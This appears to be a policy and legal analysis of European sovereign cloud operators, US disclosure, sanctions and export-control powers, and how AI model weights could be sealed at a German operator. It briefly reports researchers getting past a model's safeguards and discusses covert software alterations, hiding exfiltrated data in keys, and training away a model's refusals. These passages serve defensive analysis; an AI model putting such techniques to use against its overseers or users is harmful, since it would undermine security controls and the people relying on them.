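EU, French and German law would apply if a US court ordered a handover anyway. Article 48 of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data, and Article 32 of the Data Act restricts transfers of non-personal data. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids companies to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also bars people from gathering such information for foreign court cases outside the treaty channels. Offenders risk six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. German criminal law punishes officials who disclose official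 secrets, and contractors who do so after an authority has formally bound them to secrecy.

US judges take such laws into account without treating them as decisive. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French blocking statute did not stop an American court from ordering French companies before it to produce evidence. In a 1968 case against First National City Bank, the court weighed the two countries' interests, the hardship for the company, the place where it would have to act, its nationality and the chances of enforcing the order. It ordered the bank to hand over records from Germany, mainly because the bank risked only a civil claim there, not a criminal penalty.

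Those factors favour the operators more than they favoured the bank. The memo belongs to a government, the company and its servers are in Europe, and staff who complied would risk prosecution. An operator could not use the CLOUD Act's procedure for challenging an order that conflicts with foreign law, because that procedure protects only the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. The Cologne scholars list only Britain and Australia as having done so. The operator's lawyers would have to rely on the older approach, in which the court has discretion to weigh the competing interests.

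The prosecutor can instead use the mutual legal assistance treaties, under which the US asks France or Germany for the memo and a local court can order the operator to produce it. Hemmings and colleagues describe this route as well established but slow. The US may therefore still obtain a memo held by a European operator, but the French or German authorities decide whether to release it, and they can refuse if their security is at stake.

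### Could a US order compel an altered update?

Microsoft cannot currently reach the memo, and the possibility that it could write software to do so would give a prosecutor only a weak argument that it has the practical ability to obtain it. Courts have looked at what a company can do in the ordinary course of business, whereas Microsoft would have to write a hidden function, get it past the operator's inspection and deceive its own customer.

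The CLOUD Act would not provide the power directly either, because it does not require companies to write new software. Prosecutors would have to rely on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. They did so in February 2016, when a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. In a separate case, a judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock a phone. No higher court settled whether the Act allows such orders.

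Section 702 is the more worrying route. A directive under it can require a provider to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and to keep the collection secret. The provider can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, but the public would normally learn nothing about the case. It is unclear whether "assistance" could include altering software for another company's cloud, whose customers are not the provider's own. No such order against a cloud supplier is publicly known, but this is weak reassurance because the orders are classified.

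The operators' inspections would catch some kinds of alteration and miss others. The altered file would carry the supplier's genuine signature, so an operator would have to detect the change from what the new code did. S3NS has the best chance of doing so, because it compares each version's behaviour with that of the previous one. That comparison, or the checks on outgoing data, would probably reveal a crude function that copied files to an outside address.

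Bleu and Delos could also check for tampering with little effort by comparing the updates they receive from Microsoft. If each kept a cryptographic fingerprint of every update, an alteration aimed at only one of them would stand out, unless Microsoft routinely builds different versions for each. The two companies agreed in 2025 to cooperate in emergencies and could extend that agreement to cover these comparisons.

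An alteration that sent out no extra data would be much harder to find. For example, an update could make the cloud generate slightly predictable encryption keys. The system would behave normally and its outgoing traffic would look the same, but an agency that recorded the traffic elsewhere could decrypt it. Finding such a flaw takes an expert who reads the relevant code closely, and even then it may look like an honest mistake. Generating keys in the customer's own certified equipment would limit the damage.

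An intelligence agency may not need the supplier's help. The Cologne scholars note that the National Security Agency has confirmed exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure under Executive Order 12333. An unrepaired flaw in Azure or Google's cloud software would serve the same purpose as a planted one, and the agency could exploit it without a court order that the company's lawyers could contest.

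## When the United States orders a supplier to stop

The operators' separation from their suppliers protects customers against disclosure orders, but it does not ensure that the suppliers' updates keep arriving. Two recent cases show the effect of a cut-off order. In 2025, an International Criminal Court official lost his Microsoft mailbox because of US sanctions on him. In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models, and customers everywhere lost access to them within hours.

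### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. The sanctions barred US companies from providing Khan with financial, material or technological services. Violators risk heavy fines, and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article.

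In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025). Banks had also blocked his accounts in Britain, his home country. Some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court (PBS News, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025).

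Microsoft has given several accounts of its part. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists in June 2025 that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft repeated this in a statement to Danish media, but added that it had been in touch with the court from February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

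Most of these statements are consistent with each other. Microsoft kept serving the court as an institution, but the sanctioned man lost his account. It is still disputed who made the final decision, though Microsoft's correction weakens the claim that the court was responsible. The answer matters less to other customers than to Microsoft, because a US company that kept the account open would have risked prosecution, and the court could hardly have insisted that it do so.

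By December 2025 the sanctions covered eleven people, including eight judges. The prosecutor's office was especially exposed because it stores and analyses evidence with products from two other American companies, Relativity and eVault. Reuters reported that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw. On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with the German open-source package openDesk. The court was still using Microsoft products in 2026, and outsiders do not know how far the replacement has progressed.

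The United States has also considered sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, which would affect payroll and building security as well as email. Even without such sanctions, suppliers may cut off more services than the law requires because its terms are vague and its penalties are severe. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

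On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country.

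The restriction even applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

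The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. A US official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The decision was unusually quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

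Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for international partners. Anthropic also promised US officials early access to important new models and their safeguards. The US government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement had ended.

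European governments turned to Washington to regain access to the models. The European Commission held talks with the White House, and Britain asked for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and ENISA among the organisations that lost access, but it also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for Mythos a few days earlier, so ENISA may have lost only the prospect of access. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, had told French deputies in April that the agency did not have Mythos.

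Fortune (2026) wrote that European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could switch off AI systems built into their daily operations. This somewhat exaggerates the damage from losing these two models, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and most users could go back to Opus 4.8. A similar order against a model that a ministry had used for two years would be much more disruptive.

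European officials treated the episode as a precedent. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder. The French AI and Digital Council concluded in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch", the power to turn off a service from abroad, was no longer hypothetical. The effect on buyers lasted into the autumn. In October Dominik Asam, the finance chief of SAP, which owns Delos Cloud, named export controls among the reasons customers ask more questions about AI models, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*.

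### Software, updates and model weights under export controls

US export controls cover physical goods, software and technology (roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item). Ordinary commercial software can normally go to France or Germany without a licence. BIS can change that for a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

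Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for a ban that also applied to British civil servants and Canadian programmers.

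Critics also dispute that using a model remotely is an export. A user in Berlin sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights and code stay on the provider's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no software technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

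Bleu, S3NS and Delos Cloud could not use this argument. They install the supplier's software on their own machines, so Microsoft or Google has to send a copy to Europe, which is plainly an export. Each later update is another delivery for which BIS could demand a licence. A letter stopping those deliveries would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received, though the government would still have to explain what threat a French or German cloud posed.

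Model weights raise the same issue, because a developer can either keep them at home and answer questions remotely or send a copy abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the rule stopped being a practical obstacle to sending weights to Europe.

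Export law still applies to weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving someone access to them probably counts as releasing technology, since weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. BIS could therefore use a letter to require a licence for a shipment of weights, without reviving the 2025 rule. A European operator that already had a usable copy would be much better placed than Anthropic's customers were in June 2026, since the developer could not switch that copy off remotely. It would still depend on the developer for new versions.

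### What would keep running, and for how long

Suppose that Microsoft and Google received letters forbidding all further supplies to the three operators. Since the operators run their own control planes, their customers could still log in the next morning. The problems would build up over the following months:

| What the operator relies on | The day after the order | A year later |
|---|---|---|
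| Installed software | Runs as before | Runs, with faults that only the operator can try to repair |
| Customer data, accounts and keys | Stay with the operator | Stay with the operator |
| Security fixes | The last delivered version | None of the supplier's fixes since the order |
| Licences | Depend on the contract, and on whether any program has to check its licence with the supplier | May have expired or become impossible to renew |
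| Servers and spare parts | In stock | Stocks shrink, and replacements are hard to find if the order also covers hardware |
| Supplier's engineers | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| New services | None | The gap with the supplier's public cloud has widened |

Thales estimates that S3NS could keep its systems running for up to twelve months without Google's updates, but they might not stay secure for that long. Software makers and researchers publish about 50,000 vulnerabilities a year, Strubel said, and the number has grown by an average of 18% a year. If a cut-off affected only the European operators, Google would keep fixing its public cloud, and attackers could study the published fixes to find faults that were still open on the operators' machines.

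S3NS is probably the best prepared of the three to make its own repairs because it has access to Google's source code, but its small staff could fix only the most dangerous faults. Bleu and Delos could divide the repair work under their 2025 emergency agreement if they had the source code and people who knew it. A ministry considering either of them should ask how long the service could run without Microsoft, and whether that estimate depends on a stock of spare parts or on a team able to write security fixes.

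Twelve months is also a short time to leave a cloud. Alice & Bob has allowed about a year and a half to move only about 15 services to S3NS. A ministry with hundreds of applications would need to have chosen and tested an alternative before the order came.

Strubel pointed out that a simple patch cannot correct an AI model, because changing its behaviour means retraining it. An operator that lost contact with the developer could block some requests or filter the answers, but would have great difficulty repairing the model itself.

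The operators offer more protection when the US government sanctions one person. If it sanctioned a French judge whose mailbox was on Bleu, no Microsoft administrator could close the mailbox, and Bleu, as a French company without US operations, would have no obvious duty under American law to close it. Khan would have been better off with such an arrangement, although neither Bleu nor Delos could have taken the court as a customer.

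Some pressure would remain. Microsoft's lawyers might ask whether supplying Bleu now counted as indirectly serving the judge. Bleu's parents also do business in the United States, and the blocking of Khan's British bank accounts suggests that companies based outside the country do not always resist.

### Strubel's testimony on dependence

Strubel addressed these risks on 30 April 2026, six weeks before Lutnick's letter. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he told the inquiry that foreign powers were already using extraterritorial laws and export controls against France. He argued that the kill switch scenario does not apply to a SecNumCloud-qualified service, because technology suppliers have no role in its daily operation and so cannot interrupt it. However, he said a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for every type of cloud, because security deteriorates quickly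 without them.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked how long a service could run without updates. Strubel gave no figure, but he had said earlier that the situation would soon become untenable if Europe as a whole lost its updates. Thales' twelve months does not necessarily contradict this, because Thales was talking about losing one supplier, while Strubel was describing a cut-off from American technology in general. S3NS would then also lose updates for any other American products it uses, and its customers would lose updates for their own computers.

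Strubel rejected the term "hybrid" for clouds like S3NS, arguing that every qualified cloud contains some non-European technology. But S3NS, like Bleu, has no alternative supplier for its core software. His point about dependence outside the cloud was more persuasive. Government computers install Microsoft's updates almost automatically, he said, while S3NS examines Google's much more closely. A ministry could therefore move its applications to a qualified cloud and still have a serious problem if its Windows laptops stopped receiving fixes.

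Strubel explained that ANSSI requires a European operator because the qualification does not protect data against the operator itself. He did not consider confidential computing reliable or widely usable enough to change the rule.

Strubel also had doubts about grading sovereignty on a scale. He argued that protection from foreign law is a yes-or-no matter, and that a provider can earn a good total score while remaining fully exposed. His objection applies to the Commission's sovereignty score but less to its SEAL levels. He would use certification to establish that a service covers the main legal risks, and a score to measure how dependent it is on its suppliers. This seems right, because a ministry that reads only the certificate learns little about how long the service would last after a cut-off.

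### Microsoft's promises

Microsoft tried to reassure European governments in 2025, before the news of Khan's mailbox broke. According to Fortune, Smith promised in a speech in Brussels that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would go to court if necessary. Microsoft also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to suspend those operations.

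A promise to sue has some value, since Microsoft has the money and experience to fight the US government, as it did over the Dublin emails. But a company normally has to obey an order while contesting it, unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic had only hours to comply. Its models came back because it negotiated with the government and changed its safeguards, and no court had ruled by then on whether the order was lawful.

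Smith's promise also leaves a gap, because it refers to an order to suspend cloud operations, while the sanctions on the ICC led to the loss of one official's account. Microsoft maintains that it never stopped serving the court. On that reading, the US government could have dozens of European officials disconnected, one at a time, without triggering the promise.

The stored code is the more useful commitment because it is what Bleu and Delos would need most after a cut-off, but its value depends on when they receive it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. If he used the same wording against Microsoft, releasing the code from Switzerland to a French operator could require a licence. Bleu and Delos would be safer if they already held a current copy, with the right to use it and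 the tools to turn it into working software.

They would also need practice. Azure is an enormous product that Microsoft's own engineers maintain, and a team that had never built it from source would spend its first months learning how. Meanwhile, newly discovered faults would accumulate unfixed in the stored copy.

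## OpenAI for Germany: who would hold the weights and the keys

Delos Cloud already has to plan for losing Microsoft as a supplier. If it also serves OpenAI's models, it will depend on a second American supplier, and it may never have the model weights on its machines in a form it can read.

SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany" on 24 September 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), SAP would contribute its business software, OpenAI its AI technology and Delos the cloud. The companies planned to launch the service in 2026 and expected millions of public employees in governments, administrations and research institutions to use it.

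The service would help staff with everyday paperwork. The companies also wanted procedures such as records management to include AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. SAP planned to expand Delos's infrastructure in Germany to 4,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models. If demand grew, SAP would add capacity in its own buildings or in shared data centres.

When an agency keeps its email on Delos, only the agency has secrets to protect from the other side, but with an AI model the US supplier also has the model's weights to protect. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without paying OpenAI and retrain it to drop its safeguards. OpenAI therefore has reason to keep the weights from Delos, while the agencies have reason to keep their documents from OpenAI.

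### What had launched by December 2026

There is no public evidence that OpenAI for Germany had opened by early December 2026. Delos was late, and the interior ministry did not expect it to be ready before the first quarter of 2027. An OpenAI model could fall under several headings in the Delos catalogue that BTW Media describes, so the catalogue does not show whether the service had opened.

The companies' own statements do little to clarify who would hold the weights and keys. SAP (2025) published the announcement with the usual warning about forward-looking statements. A week later Arvato Systems, in *OpenAI & Delos Cloud* (2025), called the plan a milestone and offered to help agencies use it. Arvato's staff would work closest to the machines that run the models.

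The federal government has built its AI work around another platform, KIPITZ. In July 2026 it told parliament that KIPITZ is for sensitive official data and can process documents marked "for official use only" (Bundestag, *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, 2026). The federal IT centre, ITZBund, runs KIPITZ in its own data centres and sends no data to outside AI companies. When opposition members asked whether the government could rule out that externally hosted AI had processed internal documents, it referred them to its description of KIPITZ without confirming that it could. It did not mention Delos or OpenAI for Germany in its answers.

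Ministries set their own rules on AI use, and several direct staff to KIPITZ. Finance ministry employees may use public AI services only for publicly available information and without logging in under their own names. The construction ministry's rules cover only KIPITZ. A ministry with such rules would have to change them before its staff could put files into an OpenAI model, even one running in Germany.

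KIPITZ will also move to the federal AI platform, which T-Systems and SAP won the contract to build after Google and adesso withdrew their complaints about the tender. According to T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026), KIPITZ will be among the platform's first applications, and states and municipalities will also be able to use the platform. SAP is therefore helping to build a competitor to its own plan with OpenAI.

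SAP also sells OpenAI's technology through its "EU AI Cloud", presented in November 2025, which brings models and applications from OpenAI, the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral AI into SAP's platform for business applications (SAP, 2025). A public agency that buys one of these models through SAP would have to ask where that model runs, because the label covers several suppliers.

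In 2025 the digital ministry commissioned a study of digital sovereignty and large language models in the federal administration, according to the government's reply in the Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The government counts it among the studies that show where it needs to act. The reply does not discuss the OpenAI plan.

No known published contract, parliamentary answer or company statement specifies which models Delos would serve, where their weights would be stored, who could read them or who would hold the keys. Any account of custody must therefore be inferred from how such systems generally work. The best public clue is the plan for 4,000 GPUs. Delos would need very few to pass questions on to a model that OpenAI ran elsewhere, so the number suggests that some models, though not necessarily only OpenAI's, would run in Delos's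 own data centres.

OpenAI lets other companies' clouds offer its models. Microsoft does so on Azure, and Stegmüller's *OpenAI und AWS* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was bringing cybersecurity models to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud. Both partners are American companies under the same laws as OpenAI, so these deals are weak precedents for giving weights to a German operator.

### Three secrets

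An AI service on Delos would involve three secrets, and it is easy to lump them together as "the keys".

The agencies' data keys protect stored prompts, uploaded documents and saved conversations. OpenAI does not need these keys. If an agency or Delos holds them and OpenAI's staff cannot log in, a US disclosure order served on OpenAI should not yield any of this data.

The weight key decrypts the file that contains the model, so anyone who has both the file and the key has the model. The key matters only if OpenAI sends the weights to Delos in encrypted form.

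The signing key is used to sign new software, such as Microsoft's updates for Azure, and machines refuse software without a valid signature. OpenAI would presumably sign the program that runs its model, and the chipmakers sign the low-level software in their processors. The signing key doesn't decrypt anything, but it can undermine the other two keys. A model has to read a question to answer it, so the program that runs the model has access to the agency's text and the weights at the same time. A signed update that copied either one out would pass the signature check.

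| Secret | What its holder can do | What the agencies want | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys | Read stored prompts and documents | To hold them, or leave them with Delos | No need for them |
| Weight key | Read, copy and run the model | Assurance that nobody in the US can withdraw it | To keep it from Delos |
| Signing key | Make machines accept new software | A veto over each signed version | Assurance that Delos cannot run altered software |

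### How sealed weights reach a server

Confidential computing, the hardware protection that keeps a server's administrator out of its memory, offers a way to run a model on someone else's machine without showing them the weights. The weights arrive sealed, meaning encrypted, and only a server that can prove what software it is running receives the key:

1. OpenAI encrypts the weights and sends the file to Delos. Delos can store it and copy it as often as it likes, but cannot read it.
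2. Delos starts a server in confidential mode. The main processor encrypts a section of memory with a key generated inside the chip. The GPUs block outside access to their own memory, and data travels between the chips in encrypted form.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
4. The program that will run the model creates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key into a report together with the fingerprint. The processor signs this report with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip, and the GPUs sign a similar one. These signed reports are the attestation.
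5. Delos forwards the reports to a key release service. The service checks that the signatures lead back to the chipmakers, that the chips have no known unrepaired faults, and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved programs. It also checks that the report is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key with the server's public key and sends it back. Only that server can open it.
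7. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions. When it shuts down, it loses both the weights and the key, and has to ask again at the next start.

The agencies can use the same method to protect their data. They can run their own key release service, which hands over the data keys only to a program they have approved. The server then works only if OpenAI and the agencies have both approved exactly the same program.

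Before approving that program, the agencies would want an inspector to read its source code and look for any function that stores prompts or sends them out. OpenAI may not want to show the code to SAP, a software company, so the BSI would be a more acceptable inspector. The BSI could also compile the code itself and confirm that the resulting program has the fingerprint on the list.

The wording of the approval matters as much as the inspection. A service can approve one exact fingerprint and decide again on every new version, or it can approve any program that carries OpenAI's signature. Approval by signature is more convenient but leaves the decision to whoever holds the signing key. If a US intelligence directive forced OpenAI to alter its program, a service that approved only the exact fingerprint would reject the altered version, while one that relied on the signature would accept it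 unless Delos noticed the change.

If the release service is in the United States, every server sends a key request there when it starts. Delos can read the report in that request, but a hostile program could hide a few bytes of stolen data in the new public key, which looks random anyway. To prevent this, a server should fetch the weight key first, then lose its outside connection, and only then receive any agency data.

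The chipmakers' role is harder to remove. The processors and GPUs used for this work come mostly from American companies, whose signatures make an attestation credible. If a US agency compelled a manufacturer to sign for a fake chip, a release service would accept an unprotected machine as a protected one. The German agencies can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on a list that Delos compiled when it took delivery, because passing off a fake machine would then also require help from inside Delos.

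### Who runs the key release service

If OpenAI runs the key service from the United States, it can keep the weights from Delos as well as the hardware allows, and it can also stop the model. After a cut-off order, OpenAI would have to refuse new key requests, and each server would stop running the model when it restarted. If Delos had 500 servers and restarted each one every 30 days to install patches, it would lose about 17 a day, half of them within 15 days and all of them within 30. Delos could postpone restarts, but that would leave security holes unpatched, and any crash or power failure would still take a server out of service.

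This would contradict one of Delos's selling points. SVA describes the Delos cloud as fully autonomous and able to keep working in a crisis without software updates. That may be true of the email service, but it could not be true of an AI service whose servers had to get a key from an American company.

Putting Delos in charge of the service solves that problem, but Delos could add its own program to the approved list and use it to write the weights to an ordinary disk. OpenAI would then rely on Delos's honesty and on SAP's ability to pay damages, as it would if it had delivered readable weights.

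A single key holder cannot satisfy both sides. If OpenAI held the keys, it could withdraw the model on Washington's instructions, and if Delos held them, it could take the weights. An independent German body, such as the state-owned Bundesdruckerei, whose subsidiary already issues Delos's certificates, would have no commercial use for the weights. But the German state would own the key holder and could also put legal pressure on the operator. That combination may worry OpenAI and the US government more than SAP does.

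OpenAI and Delos could also split the key so that each release needs both of them. Neither could then read the weights alone, but either could stop the service, so a cut-off order would still work. If three parties held shares and any two could release the key, Delos and an independent body could keep the service running without OpenAI, but they could also copy the model. They could override OpenAI's refusal at any time, not only in a crisis, unless something other than their good faith limited what they could approve.

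The most promising design puts the release service in sealed hardware in Germany. OpenAI would load the weight key and a fixed list of approved fingerprints onto the device, then lose its connection to it. Delos could restart its servers at any time but could not change the list. A cut-off order would stop new versions of the model but not the one already installed. OpenAI would give up its power to withdraw the model and would have to trust that nobody could break into a device in someone else's building.

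A contract could settle much of this in advance. Delos Cloud has an emergency agreement with Microsoft, but no comparable one with OpenAI is publicly known. It would need to specify whether the weight key expires, how long Delos may run the last delivered version, and whether OpenAI must hand over anything more if an order stops it from supporting the model. Although a contract cannot override a US order, it can allow the model to keep running without any action by OpenAI.

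### What physical possession still allows

Sealing the weights does not fully protect them from Delos, which owns the servers and controls physical access to them. Researchers have published several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server read protected memory or obtained the secrets that its attestation reports rely on. Chipmakers generally do not promise that their protections will withstand someone who can open the machine. They fix some of these weaknesses in new chips, but data centres keep their servers for years.

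An attacker who extracted the signing secret from a single processor could obtain the weight key by impersonating a genuine server. The release service can block that chip once someone discovers the theft, but it cannot take back a key it has already sent. This supports Strubel's view that confidential computing cannot yet replace trust in the operator.

The risk falls mainly on OpenAI, because the agencies have chosen to trust Delos and a weakness that only Delos's own staff can exploit changes little for them. SAP has no obvious reason to steal a model, since it would lose its American business and its reputation. A more realistic thief is an insider working for a foreign intelligence service. More people could get near the machines if SAP rented space for them, as the announcement allows.

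OpenAI might therefore want cameras, locked cages or its own inspectors in the server rooms. This would reverse the arrangement at Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, where a German trustee watched an American company's engineers. It would also bring an American supplier's staff closer to the servers than Delos's promise of separation allows. A workable compromise would be joint inspections in which Delos's staff control the doors and nobody connects to the running machines.

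Delos or an agency could also copy some of the model's abilities without access to the weights, by collecting a large number of answers and training a smaller model on them, a method known as distillation. Encryption would not prevent this, because the customer has paid for the answers and must be able to read them. OpenAI could forbid distillation by contract, but it could hardly detect it without usage records, which the agencies would not want to share.

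### The 4,000 GPUs as 500 copies

The companies did not specify the type of server. AI servers commonly have eight GPUs, so 4,000 GPUs would fill 500 of them. If each GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, a server has 1,536 gigabytes. A model of 1,000 gigabytes would fit on one server and leave 536 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. If every server ran this model, Delos would have 500 complete copies of it in protected memory, and a thief would need only one. If the model needed two servers, there would be 250 copies.

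Power is a practical limit on the plan. A server of this type draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts, so 500 of them need five to seven megawatts, plus cooling. BTW Media found no published figures for the power supply, cooling or rack density of Delos's data centres, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sites could house the machines.

With two million users, Delos would have one server for every 4,000 people. That is plausibly enough for short questions, since few people ask one at the same moment. The companies also want to offer agents that work on a file for an hour, which would use up the capacity much faster.

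The time needed to copy the one-terabyte file depends on the connection:

| Network speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

OpenAI could therefore deliver a new model to Delos within minutes, and an intruder with a fast line could remove a readable copy just as quickly. Limits on outgoing traffic are a good defence against this, because a chatbot sends out very little data. If two million employees each received 20 answers a day of 2,000 characters, the total would be about 80 gigabytes a day. A stolen terabyte would equal more than 12 days of normal traffic, and a thief staying below 1% of the daily volume would need almost three and a half years to remove it.

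SVA describes the BSI as monitoring and controlling the traffic that leaves Delos, which would suit this kind of check. But limits on traffic don't stop a thief who already has the encrypted file, because the thief then needs only the weight key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Once OpenAI had shipped the encrypted file, it would have to assume that copies existed elsewhere, and the secrecy of the model would depend entirely on the key and the hardware that protects it.

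### Four arrangements and three kinds of order

Sealed weights are one of four ways in which Delos could offer an AI model. They differ in what a US disclosure order, a US cut-off order and a demand by Germany, the host state, would obtain:

| Arrangement | US disclosure order | US cut-off order | Demand by the German state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delos passes questions to a model that OpenAI runs | Any prompts and answers that OpenAI has kept | The service stops at once | Records on Delos, but no weights |
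| Sealed weights at Delos | No prompts if nothing leaves the server, at most a log of key requests | No new versions, and the installed one runs only while servers can get the key | The encrypted file and the machines, but not the key |
| Readable weights at Delos, under licence | Only what Delos has sent for support | No new versions, but the installed one keeps running | The complete model |
| Open weights | Nothing about the agencies' use | No effect on copies already downloaded | A model that anyone can download |

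Forwarding questions to OpenAI would be the easiest arrangement for the company and the worst for the agencies. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* raised the CLOUD Act as a problem for the whole plan because Azure is an American product, and that concern is strongest under this arrangement. OpenAI would receive the text in readable form and process it on machines it controlled, so a US court could easily find possession, custody or control. Delos could remove names before forwarding a question, but a description of an unannounced arms sale would still identify the ministry. Customers would also be as exposed to a cut-off order as Anthropic's were in June 2026.

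Sealed weights protect the agencies well against disclosure, provided that the agencies approve the exact program and Delos controls the network around it. A US court could order OpenAI to hand over its own copy of the model, but that would reveal nothing about a German ministry. Protection against a cut-off depends on the location and terms of the key release service, and the companies have published neither. If a German court ordered Delos to surrender the machines, the authorities would get hardware that loses its secrets when unplugged. They might still have the skill to attack a running server, a risk OpenAI would have to consider.

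Licensing readable weights to Delos would suit the agencies best. Delos could inspect the model, adapt it to German administrative language and restart it without needing anyone's permission. With enough expertise, it could also retrain the model to correct a fault. OpenAI would depend on Delos's security to protect a very valuable asset, and on German law to limit what the state could demand. An intelligence service might want to use the model for purposes that the licence forbids. OpenAI could sue Delos for breach of contract, but it could not undo the disclosure of the weights. The US government could also require an export licence for sending the weights to Germany.

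Few labs are likely to accept this for their strongest models, for safety as well as commercial reasons. Someone with readable weights can train away a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and the lab would not notice because it could no longer see how the model was used. The objection is weaker for older or less capable models, which may be enough for a ministry that mainly wants letters summarised.

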